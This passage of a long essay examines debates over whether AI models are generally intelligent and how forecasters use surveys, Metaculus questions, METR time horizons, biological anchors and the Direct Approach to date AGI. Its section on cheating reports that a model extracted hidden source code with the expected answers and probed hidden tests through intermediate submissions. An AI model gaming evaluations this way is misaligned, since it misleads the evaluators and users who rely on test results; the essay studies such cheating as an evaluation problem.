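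No computer program could meet that condition, since its instructions always account fully for what it does. The condition would also wrongly imply that nobody was ever intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons. "Predicting the next token" describes the model's task more than its method, as the Othello model showed. Johnson quotes Bergen as saying that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

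Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that engineers design language models to produce the signs by which people recognise thought, so it is circular to use those signs to certify that the models think. A model that passes the bar exam behaves *as if* it knows the law, and saying that it knows the law is a further inference. He blames functionalism, which he takes to be the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. That is closer to behaviourism, because a functionalist would also ask how the machine is organised inside. Chen and colleagues need neither view if behaviour is only evidence of intelligence, though their account of world models leans towards behaviourism.

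A test result can still be informative when the test-taker has trained for the test. A flying school trains its students to pass a flying test, and those who pass can usually fly, because it is hard to land an aeroplane repeatedly in different winds without being able to. Salvaggio's charge is most convincing where it is much easier to produce the sign of a quality than to have the quality, as with sounding sympathetic. He treats programming differently, because code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

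The same distinction helps in judging Emily Bender's claim that readers supply the meaning of a model's text. Her claim plausibly explains why a lonely person might feel that a chatbot understands them. But a reader's interpretation can't make a broken program run or a false proof valid. Bender could reply that a working program doesn't show that the model meant anything by it, but the model would still be capable of writing one.

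*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* defends the use of behavioural evidence by shifting the burden of proof to sceptics. It holds that if a chatbot can discuss what a house is for, correct misconceptions about houses and apply the concept to new cases, a sceptic who says it still doesn't understand must name a further observable criterion that it fails. Sceptics can do this without abandoning their position, since researchers can observe a model's activations as well as its outputs, but they can't reasonably reject every observable criterion in advance.

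Mitchell thinks researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she recommends adapting the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, and cites as a warning Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof and stopped when he noticed small, unintended movements by the people watching. The first tests missed this, and the psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered it largely through a better behavioural test, in which the people asking the questions didn't know the answers.

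### Disagreement about what models can do

Some of the critics mainly dispute the models' performance. The other letter to *Nature* came from the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. A longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that developers can train models for benchmarks and that the models then do worse in slightly different real settings. It calls the models brittle, sensitive to prompt wording and dependent on people to set and correct their tasks.

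Their most useful evidence is an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence about a source was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give a confident rating even when told that the matter was uncertain. A score based only on the ratings would not have shown this difference, but the difference is still behavioural, so a test that also scored confidence would detect it.

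Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is a forecast of AI's economic effects, which depend on costs and adoption as well as ability. They also cite analyses from 2023 to support the claim that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in most jobs, but these are too old to establish what the models of 2026 can do.

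They also discount models' solutions to open mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős, because these mostly recombined known techniques. According to a paper quoted at Leiter Reports, the right expert could easily have found one set of these solutions. These assessments date from around the beginning of 2026 and don't cover what models have done since.

The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, gives a different example. Legal scholars find that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Leiter's explanation is that judges are sometimes moved by policy or politics but cite only the law in their opinions, so the opinions a model is trained on leave out the real reasons. One contributor answers that this would be ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. That seems right, because a brilliant law student with access only to the same opinions would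 make the same mistake.

### Disagreement about the term

Each side accuses the other of changing the definition. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's complaint that people dismiss an ability as mechanical as soon as a machine acquires it. People treated chess as a proxy for thinking, for example, until a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that people have instead weakened the definition of "AGI" recently so that current models qualify.

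They appeal to older definitions of intelligence. In 2007, for example, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This ability comes in degrees, and the definition sets no threshold for general intelligence, so it can't show by itself that current models fall short.

Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* claimed in 2023 that AI had achieved generality, and compared the models with ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run any kind of program. On this view, general intelligence depends on the range of tasks a system can attempt, so a system can have it while being bad at many of them. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, makes the more qualified claim that models have expert-level competence at many cognitive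 tasks, but unevenly. He wants to judge them by what they do rather than what they are.

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in yet another way. They found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and called the common factor *g*. This is a pattern across many test-takers, so one can't find it by listing the tasks that a single model can do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that the AI debate has largely ignored the psychologists' definition.

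*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, criticises Chen and colleagues for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people use for something close to superintelligence. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities and concludes that the answer to the Comment's question is yes in one sense and no in another. This is probably the best answer to the question as worded. Someone who needs a definite answer, for a contract or a forecast, has to replace the term with a list of abilities and a standard for each.

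### What would change their minds?

Many critics object on more than one ground, but separating the grounds makes clearer which evidence is relevant to which critic. The last column below lists what should change each critic's mind, given their arguments.

| Who | Main ground | What should change their view |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Performance | Frequent failure at ordinary new tasks, bad enough that people would doubt a human's general intelligence |
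| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Performance and the meaning of "AGI" | Reliable work in unfamiliar settings, with suitable doubt and little human help |
| Conner | The meaning of "general intelligence" | A system that forms and pursues its own goals in new situations |
| Maudlin | Behaviour as evidence | Evidence that a model produces its answers in a way appropriately similar to ours |
| Salvaggio | Behaviour as evidence | Perhaps success where imitating the signs of thought would not be enough |
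| Vannacci | Behaviour as evidence | Nothing that a known program does, if his condition is taken literally |

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gave some of them new evidence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era", but *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. According to TNW, the model solved nearly all of the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 games, but the foundation said it was not claiming AGI. A Japanese news report, ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化*, gives the foundation's reason, which is that the games are a limited test in closed environments, so a near-perfect score does not prove AGI.

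ARC Prize can say this consistently even though it has treated low scores as evidence against AGI. If ordinary people can work out an unfamiliar game and a system can't, the system lacks part of general intelligence, but a system that can may still lack some other part. The risk is that the foundation and others will respond to each solved test by proposing a harder one, and never say what would be enough. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported one condition from Chollet, that a true AGI shouldn't need task-specific human guidance. The harness behind the 99.9% score manages long conversations of any kind, so it doesn't obviously break that condition.

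Marcus, a critic, was partly won over by the model. ARC Prize had found that it recorded the rules of each game as compact logical statements in its own shorthand. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and took the finding as vindication of his long-standing argument that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He still denied that the score proved AGI, and said the key question was how robust the ability is. He expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks, a prediction that users can check.

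## How do forecasters use capability thresholds?

Marcus's prediction about open-ended work doesn't depend on a definition of intelligence, and neither do most published forecasts of AI. A forecaster picks a capability threshold, such as doing every job more cheaply than people, and estimates when AI systems will cross it. To make the estimate, the forecaster can ask experts, use a public question with written rules for deciding the answer, or extend a trend in test results. None of these methods requires the machine to understand anything or be conscious, but each still makes some assumption about the machine.

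### Asking experts for a date

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. It asked about two thresholds:

- **High-level machine intelligence** arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
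- **Full automation of labor** arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

In both cases, the researchers told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. A machine could therefore cross either threshold even if everyone could tell it was a machine.

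| Threshold | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by (2022 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is odd because an occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years.

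Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name one that would be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, which are close to their own work. Some may also have considered adoption despite the instructions, or counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task.

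Another change of wording also had a large effect. Some respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability that it would exist by certain years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. The published date, 2047, gives the two groups equal weight. It would be hard to defend as a more precise forecast than AI researchers in 2023 expecting high-level machine intelligence around the middle of the century.

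The choice of threshold also affects forecasts when the wording is otherwise the same. In a 2018 survey reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked when AI would be able to do given shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median respondent expected an even chance of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the forecast time.

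A more recent study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, used a more detailed threshold. It surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records) in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system could cost up to five times as much as the human labour.

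The panel forecast whether most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and if so when, rather than directly forecasting when one would exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement, and the median date if agreement came was 2050. For superforecasters, the figures were 80% and 2047.

Someone who held all of the experts' median views would give a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, not an even chance of AGI by then. The 40% is half of 80%, the median probability that agreement would ever come. The experts gave 2065 as the date by which agreement would be 75% likely, if it came at all, which makes the probability 60% by that date. It would therefore reach 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

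This threshold is in several ways lower than that of AI Impacts, since it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. The date is still no earlier, so the forecast depends on who answers as well as on the question. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 from another group. It uses the term "human-level machine intelligence", which shares the abbreviation HLMI with the AI Impacts term but means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The project calls its respondents' expectations fairly aggressive.

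These thresholds don't specify how a machine has to work, but respondents' views about that can still affect their forecasts. A researcher who thinks no machine could do every job without understanding, and that understanding is a long way off, will give a late date. The published medians don't show how much such views affected the results.

### Writing rules for settling a question

On the forecasting site Metaculus, members predict the date of an event, and written rules determine when it has happened. Two of its questions supply many of the AGI dates that people quote. A member named Anthony (2020) opened the easier one, about the first "weakly general AI system". In its early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, one system has to meet four conditions:

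- Reliably pass a Turing Test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences like "The piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too narrow", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages. The training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
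- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

The other question is about the first "general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of it on a site where people bet play money, gives these conditions:

- Pass a two-hour Turing Test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine.
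- Assemble a detailed model car, or something equivalent, from written instructions when connected to suitable robotic hardware.
- Average at least 90% on a set of questions from many fields, with no field below 75%.
- Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

In both cases, the system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or describe its progress in the game. Developers can't just connect separate programs, such as a chess program and a chatbot. This is the only condition on how the system is built, and testers would check it by asking the system about what it is doing.

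Each list combines capability thresholds with a test of whether the model can pass as human. A model that outperformed every scientist but always admitted to being an AI would not meet the criteria on either list. Rose Hadshar, in a write-up with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a tournament the institute ran in 2022 whose AGI criteria also included a two-hour adversarial Turing Test. The institute's 2026 panel dropped any such requirement, which makes its threshold more relevant to the economy.

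A system might pass all the tests and still not convince people that it is AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders are betting on whether the market's author will be comfortable calling the first system that meets the harder list AGI. The author worries that a rigid model that cannot create new capabilities for itself could qualify. Traders put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%, though very few took part.

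The medians for the easier question have moved back and forth:

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | not available |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

From August 2025 to July 2026, the expected date of weakly general AI moved 16 months later, even though models improved a great deal in that time. When a user opened the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was even earlier, 18 October 2025, a date that has since passed.

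Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to happen in each of the ten years from 2026 to 2035, which puts the median at the end of 2030. If two years pass without it, eight equally likely years remain, and the median moves to the end of 2031. The forecaster needn't have learned anything else discouraging about AI.

A system has to meet every condition, so the hardest one determines when it reaches the threshold. One trader on Manifold bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule about unified systems. Getting better at programming doesn't help a model explore an Atari game, and a company has little reason to spend money showing that its model can do so. The SAT condition may get harder as AI improves. Developers train models on more and more web text, which includes many old SAT exams, so a newer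 model could be better at mathematics and still exceed the limit of ten exams in its training data.

In the same period, the date for the harder question moved earlier. This suggests that forecasters had not become more pessimistic about AI in general, and that the delay had more to do with the easier question's conditions or the passing of time.

Metaculus listed both questions as unresolved on 26 October 2026, but its forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived by 23 September. That forecast could be reasonable, because the rules date the arrival to when a qualifying system is publicly described, even if it is judged to qualify only later. A model that was already public could therefore turn out to have been the first. Some forecasters may also not have updated their old predictions.

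### Extending a trend

METR's time horizon gives forecasters a number they can track for each new model. To calculate it, METR first estimates how long each task takes people. It pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people took one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours. Failed attempts don't affect the time, so a task that most people failed could count as short if those who succeeded were quick. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded.

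METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers are enough to estimate its chance on an eight-hour task:

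1. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and ln 4 is 1.386. The logarithms of 289 and 27 differ by 2.371, so *β* is 1.386 / 2.371, or about 0.585.
2. Eight hours is 480 minutes. The difference ln 289 − ln 480 is −0.507, and multiplying it by *β* gives −0.297.
3. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^0.297), or about 43%.

So the model's estimated chance of success falls only from 50% to 43% when the task gets 66% longer. Like the GPT-5 results described earlier, these figures are averages over tasks, and the model may always solve some tasks and never solve others.

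The same curve gives Claude Opus 4.5 an 11% chance on a task that takes a person about 167 hours, or a month of work. That seems far too high, and METR had no tasks of that length to check it. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests a different curve, in which an agent has the same chance of going wrong in each minute of the task. A half-life of 289 minutes would give a 32% chance on the eight-hour task and about one in 27 billion on the month-long one. But it would also put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes, more than three times the measured value, so the half-life curve fits Claude Opus 4.5 badly. Both curves give a 50% chance at 289 minutes, but neither is a safe guide to tasks much longer than the ones METR used.

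Most forecasts instead extend the growth of the 50% horizon from one model to the next. METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and extrapolated to a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. More recently, it has doubled about every four months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A one-month horizon is 167 working hours, or 3.8 more doublings. Models would reach it around May 2027 if each doubling took four months, and around May 2028 if each took seven.

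The exact length of the time horizons has a fairly small effect on the forecast. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix problems in its internal code, and that the models' success matched the contractors' times better. Measuring in maintainers' time would shorten the horizons by the same factor, but if horizons double every four months, this would delay the forecast by only about 9 to 17 months. A change in the growth rate could shift the forecast much more.

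Even experienced forecasters have predicted slower progress than this trend implies. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The panel's superforecasters expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, and the experts expected it by 2030. Extending the trend from Mythos Preview would put that horizon between late 2026 and early 2027. The panelists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

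### Does an hour of human work mean the same to a machine?

Forecasters can use the time horizon without assuming that a model thinks or understands. They do have to assume that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models, and that this pattern is regular enough for one number to summarise a model's ability.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems solved it, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A system that could do three-minute tasks therefore needed little improvement to do 30-minute ones, but much more to get from 30 minutes to five hours, although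 both are tenfold increases.

A steady doubling time therefore doesn't mean steady progress in ability. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and the flat stretch matters less for new forecasts because leading models passed it long ago. But the relationship could bend again beyond the longest tasks in METR's set, and nobody would have seen it yet.

The construct validity of METR's tasks is also in question, because they may not represent real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times came from a small, biased sample of people. He concludes that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR concedes much of the criticism of its tasks, including that they rarely penalise mistakes.

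But Witkin's conclusion goes too far, because METR has looked for some of the effects he worries about. It rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy ones. That supports using the trend, at least for tasks where a program can still check the answer.

METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. When models had to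 design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results don't show a trend in judgement, since that would require results from several generations of models on the same tasks. But they are a good reason not to use the software trend alone to predict when research will be automated.

### Running out of tasks, and cheating

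To find a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and Lee explains that this made it difficult to put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR's confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval implies a one-month horizon sometime between July 2026 and October 2027.

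In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR used five separate tasks, including a competition in training a small language model and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. That question is closer to what many forecasters care about, but the answer is harder to plot on a graph.

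Cheating is another problem, and longer tasks won't solve it. It became serious in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model does better by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

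The estimate of the horizon depends heavily on what METR does with these runs:

| How cheating counts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | What this takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed without cheating |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are a fair sample of what it can do |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given | Any way of passing is acceptable |

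METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. A forecaster could move a predicted date by that much by changing only the scoring.

To choose among them, an evaluator has to judge which methods the task allowed and whether the model used any others. Programs and human reviewers check the runs for disallowed methods, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The evaluator also has to guess what the model would have done without the shortcut, because a run that used one doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task by allowed methods.

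An evaluator can make these judgements without deciding whether the model understood that it was cheating, because METR's definition concerns the model's actions, not its intentions. But the evaluator has to look beyond the final output, since a solution copied from hidden code can be identical to an honest one. A time horizon is therefore not purely a behavioural test. Block thought that how a machine arrives at an answer matters to whether it is intelligent, and here it also matters to measuring capability. METR, however, can find the relevant steps in a record of the commands the model ran, so it doesn't need a theory of the model's mind.

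The right figure also depends on what is being forecast. An employer who wants working software has no use for a program that passes the tests by reading the answers, so it makes sense to count cheating as failure when predicting automation. Someone worried about AI systems breaking into computers might be more interested in the cheating itself, since it can take considerable skill.

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but because the judgement relies partly on the trend, it can't also serve as independent evidence that the trend has continued.

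### Starting from the brain

Surveys, question rules and time horizons all define a threshold by what a machine does. The researcher Ajeya Cotra started from the brain instead in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation training a transformative model would take, and when someone could afford it, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

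The "anchors" are biological quantities used to estimate how much computation might be enough. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, it does about 10^24 over 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds. That total is one possible anchor for training a machine. The largest anchor is all the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems throughout evolution, which Cotra put at about 10^41 operations. The anchors in between are estimates for training a neural network that uses about as much computation as a brain when it runs. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them.

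The range is very wide, and later models have given some evidence about its lower end. Meta reported using about 4 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, some 40 times the figure for a human lifetime, and that model did not transform the economy. This counts against taking the lifetime figure at face value, but it has little effect on the overall forecast, because Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight.

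Cotra's method makes a stronger assumption about the machine than the others do. It assumes that roughly brain-like amounts of computation, with methods like those of 2020, would be enough for transformative abilities. The assumption doesn't concern understanding or consciousness, and it could hold for a machine that works quite differently from a brain. But the forecast depends on how much computation brains perform, which neuroscientists can estimate only very roughly, and on whether that amount is a good guide to what a machine would need. Forecasts that extend METR's trend don't depend on either.

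Cotra's forecasting model can address abilities that no existing AI model has, for which there are no test scores to extrapolate. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a later forecasting model, the Direct Approach, that is similar to Cotra's but estimates the required computation from scaling laws instead of from the brain. Scaling laws relate an AI model's training to how well it predicts text.

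## Can indistinguishability from humans be used to forecast?

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed the Direct Approach in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), while at Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They ask how much computation it would take to train a language model whose writing an expert could not distinguish from another expert's. This is the Turing Test's standard, but they use it to forecast when a model will be good enough at scientific research to transform the economy.

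### Why imitation gives an upper bound

The premise is that "indistinguishability implies competence". If even an excellent judge can't tell a model's research papers from those of human scientists, the model writes papers at least as well as the scientists do. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can be competent and still be distinguishable from humans, as are the Go programs that no human can beat.

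This is why the method gives only an upper bound. Suppose it would take 10^35 operations to train a model that imitates scientists well enough. Anyone who had that much computation could automate the writing of papers by imitation. But another method might produce equally good papers with only 10^28 operations, though nobody would mistake them for a person's. Automating the writing of papers therefore takes at most 10^35 operations, and possibly far fewer.

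Barnett and Besiroglu measure how well a model imitates people by its k-performance, the average number of samples a judge needs to reliably distinguish its output from a human expert's. Suppose a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves to recognise a chess program. Most games end sooner, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. For text, a sample is a token (a word or part of a word), and the threshold for research is roughly the number of tokens in a scientific paper.

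Barnett explains in his blog post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that he had tried a simpler method in 2021. He extended the trend in how well models predict text until it reached "human-level" performance, which he took to be the point where the only remaining errors come from the unpredictability of the text itself. But the scaling laws imply that a model would need infinite computation to reach that point. The Direct Approach is instead based on how close to that point a model has to get.

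### From prediction errors to a judge's verdict

Developers first train a language model to predict each token of human text from the tokens before it. The model's loss, *L*, is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 20% would have a loss of ln 5, or about 1.6.

Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because a writer could continue most sentences in several ways. This minimum is the entropy of the text, written *L*∞. The excess above it comes from the model's own mistakes. If *p* is the probability that a human writer would choose a given token at that point, then:

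*L* − *L*∞ = the average of ln(*p*/*q*) over human text

Statisticians call this the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the human writer and the model. It is zero only if the model's probability for every continuation matches the human writer's.

A judge can use the same ratio to work out whether a human or a machine is writing. Suppose a coin toss decides which one writes, and an ideal judge who knows *p* and *q* for every token reads the text one token at a time. If the next word is "however", which the human would write here 2% of the time and the machine 1% of the time, it doubles the odds that the writer is human. If the machine is twice as likely as the human to write the word after that, the odds return to even.

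The judge keeps a running total of ln(*p*/*q*) and stops when the odds reach 10 to 1 either way, which happens when the total reaches ln 10 (about 2.3) or −ln 10. When the human is writing, each token adds *L* − *L*∞ on average. The total goes up and down a great deal, but it drifts towards the right answer. The average number of tokens the judge needs, *T*, is therefore roughly:

*T* ≈ ln 10 / (*L* − *L*∞)

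This simple version of the formula comes from *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024), an essay that explains the method. It somewhat overestimates *T*, because the total reaches the wrong limit about one time in eleven. It also assumes that the total drifts equally fast when the machine is writing, which is a reasonable approximation if the machine is already close to the human.

Real judges don't know these probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge reacts to each token in the same direction as the ideal judge, but that the total moves only 1/*s* as far. They call *s* the slowdown factor. A judge who noticed only a fraction 1/*s* of the evidence would do equally well on average. Either way, the human judge needs *s* times as many tokens:

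*T* ≈ *s* × ln 10 / (*L* − *L*∞)

This number is the model's k-performance for that judge.

### The computation needed for one paper

To find out how much computation a given excess loss requires, Barnett and Besiroglu use a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, after training more than 400 language models:

*L* = *L*∞ + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* is the number of tokens in its training data, and *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the results. Training takes about 6*ND* operations. If a developer chooses *N* and *D* to get the lowest loss from a total of *C* operations, Liu's version of the law is:

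*L* − *L*∞ = 1070 / *C*^0.154

Liu assumes that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Raising that to the power 0.154 gives about 7,900, so the excess loss is 1070 / 7,900, or about 0.14. An ideal judge would then need 2.3 / 0.14, or about 17 tokens, to recognise the model. A judge ten times slower would need about 170.

Running the calculation backwards shows what a longer imitation requires. For the slower judge to need 10,000 tokens, the excess loss must be 10 × 2.3 / 10,000, or 0.0023. *C*^0.154 must then be about 465,000, which makes *C* about 6 × 10^36.

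| Operations in training | Excess loss | Tokens for an ideal judge | Tokens for a judge ten times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 0.14 | 17 | 170 |
| 2 × 10^30 | 0.023 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 6 × 10^36 | 0.0023 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Imitating people for ten times as long takes about three million times as much computation, so small changes in *s* or in the required length greatly change the amount of computation needed.

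Barnett and Besiroglu estimated the slowdown factor and the required length by asking Epoch's staff. They put the 15th and 85th percentiles at about 10 and 289 for the slowdown factor, and at 3,129 and 141,714 tokens for the required length. An average scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long, according to Epoch AI's page on the forecasting model built from this method.

With the shorter length and the slower judge, Liu's formula gives about 10^24 operations, less than his figure for GPT-4. With the longer length and the quicker judge, it gives about 2 × 10^44. These results differ by twenty orders of magnitude, although both combinations are less likely than the separate percentiles suggest. Barnett and Besiroglu criticise Cotra's biological anchors for a range about that wide. Their better argument for the new method is that experiments could narrow the range. For example, volunteers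 could reveal a text word by word until they were 90% sure whether a person wrote it, and researchers could compare their speed with an ideal judge's.

Liu concluded, much more confidently, that the first AGI almost certainly won't be a scaled-up GPT, meaning a model trained only to predict lightly filtered text. In his view, it will need something else, such as better data or a better design. He calculated that training a model to imitate a 4,000-word paper would take about two billion times GPT-4's computation. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, the new model would cost $2 × 10^16, or about 200 years of the world's economic output.

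But Liu's cost depends on a slowdown factor of 10. With Epoch's median of 53, the same model would cost about $400 billion, or a day and a half of world output. Liu's figure also leaves out falling costs. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Ten years at that rate would cut Liu's 200 years of world output to about a week. If human judges are as quick as Liu thinks, imitating a whole paper with 2023 methods would have been prohibitively expensive, but that is weak evidence about what developers could afford later.

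### What a slow judge misses

Liu based his estimate of the slowdown factor on *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or an AI. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after about 30 to 50 tokens. Liu compared this with what an ideal judge would have learned from the same amount of text, and got a factor of 5 to 14. The estimate is rough because the game used several models and he could estimate the computation behind only one.

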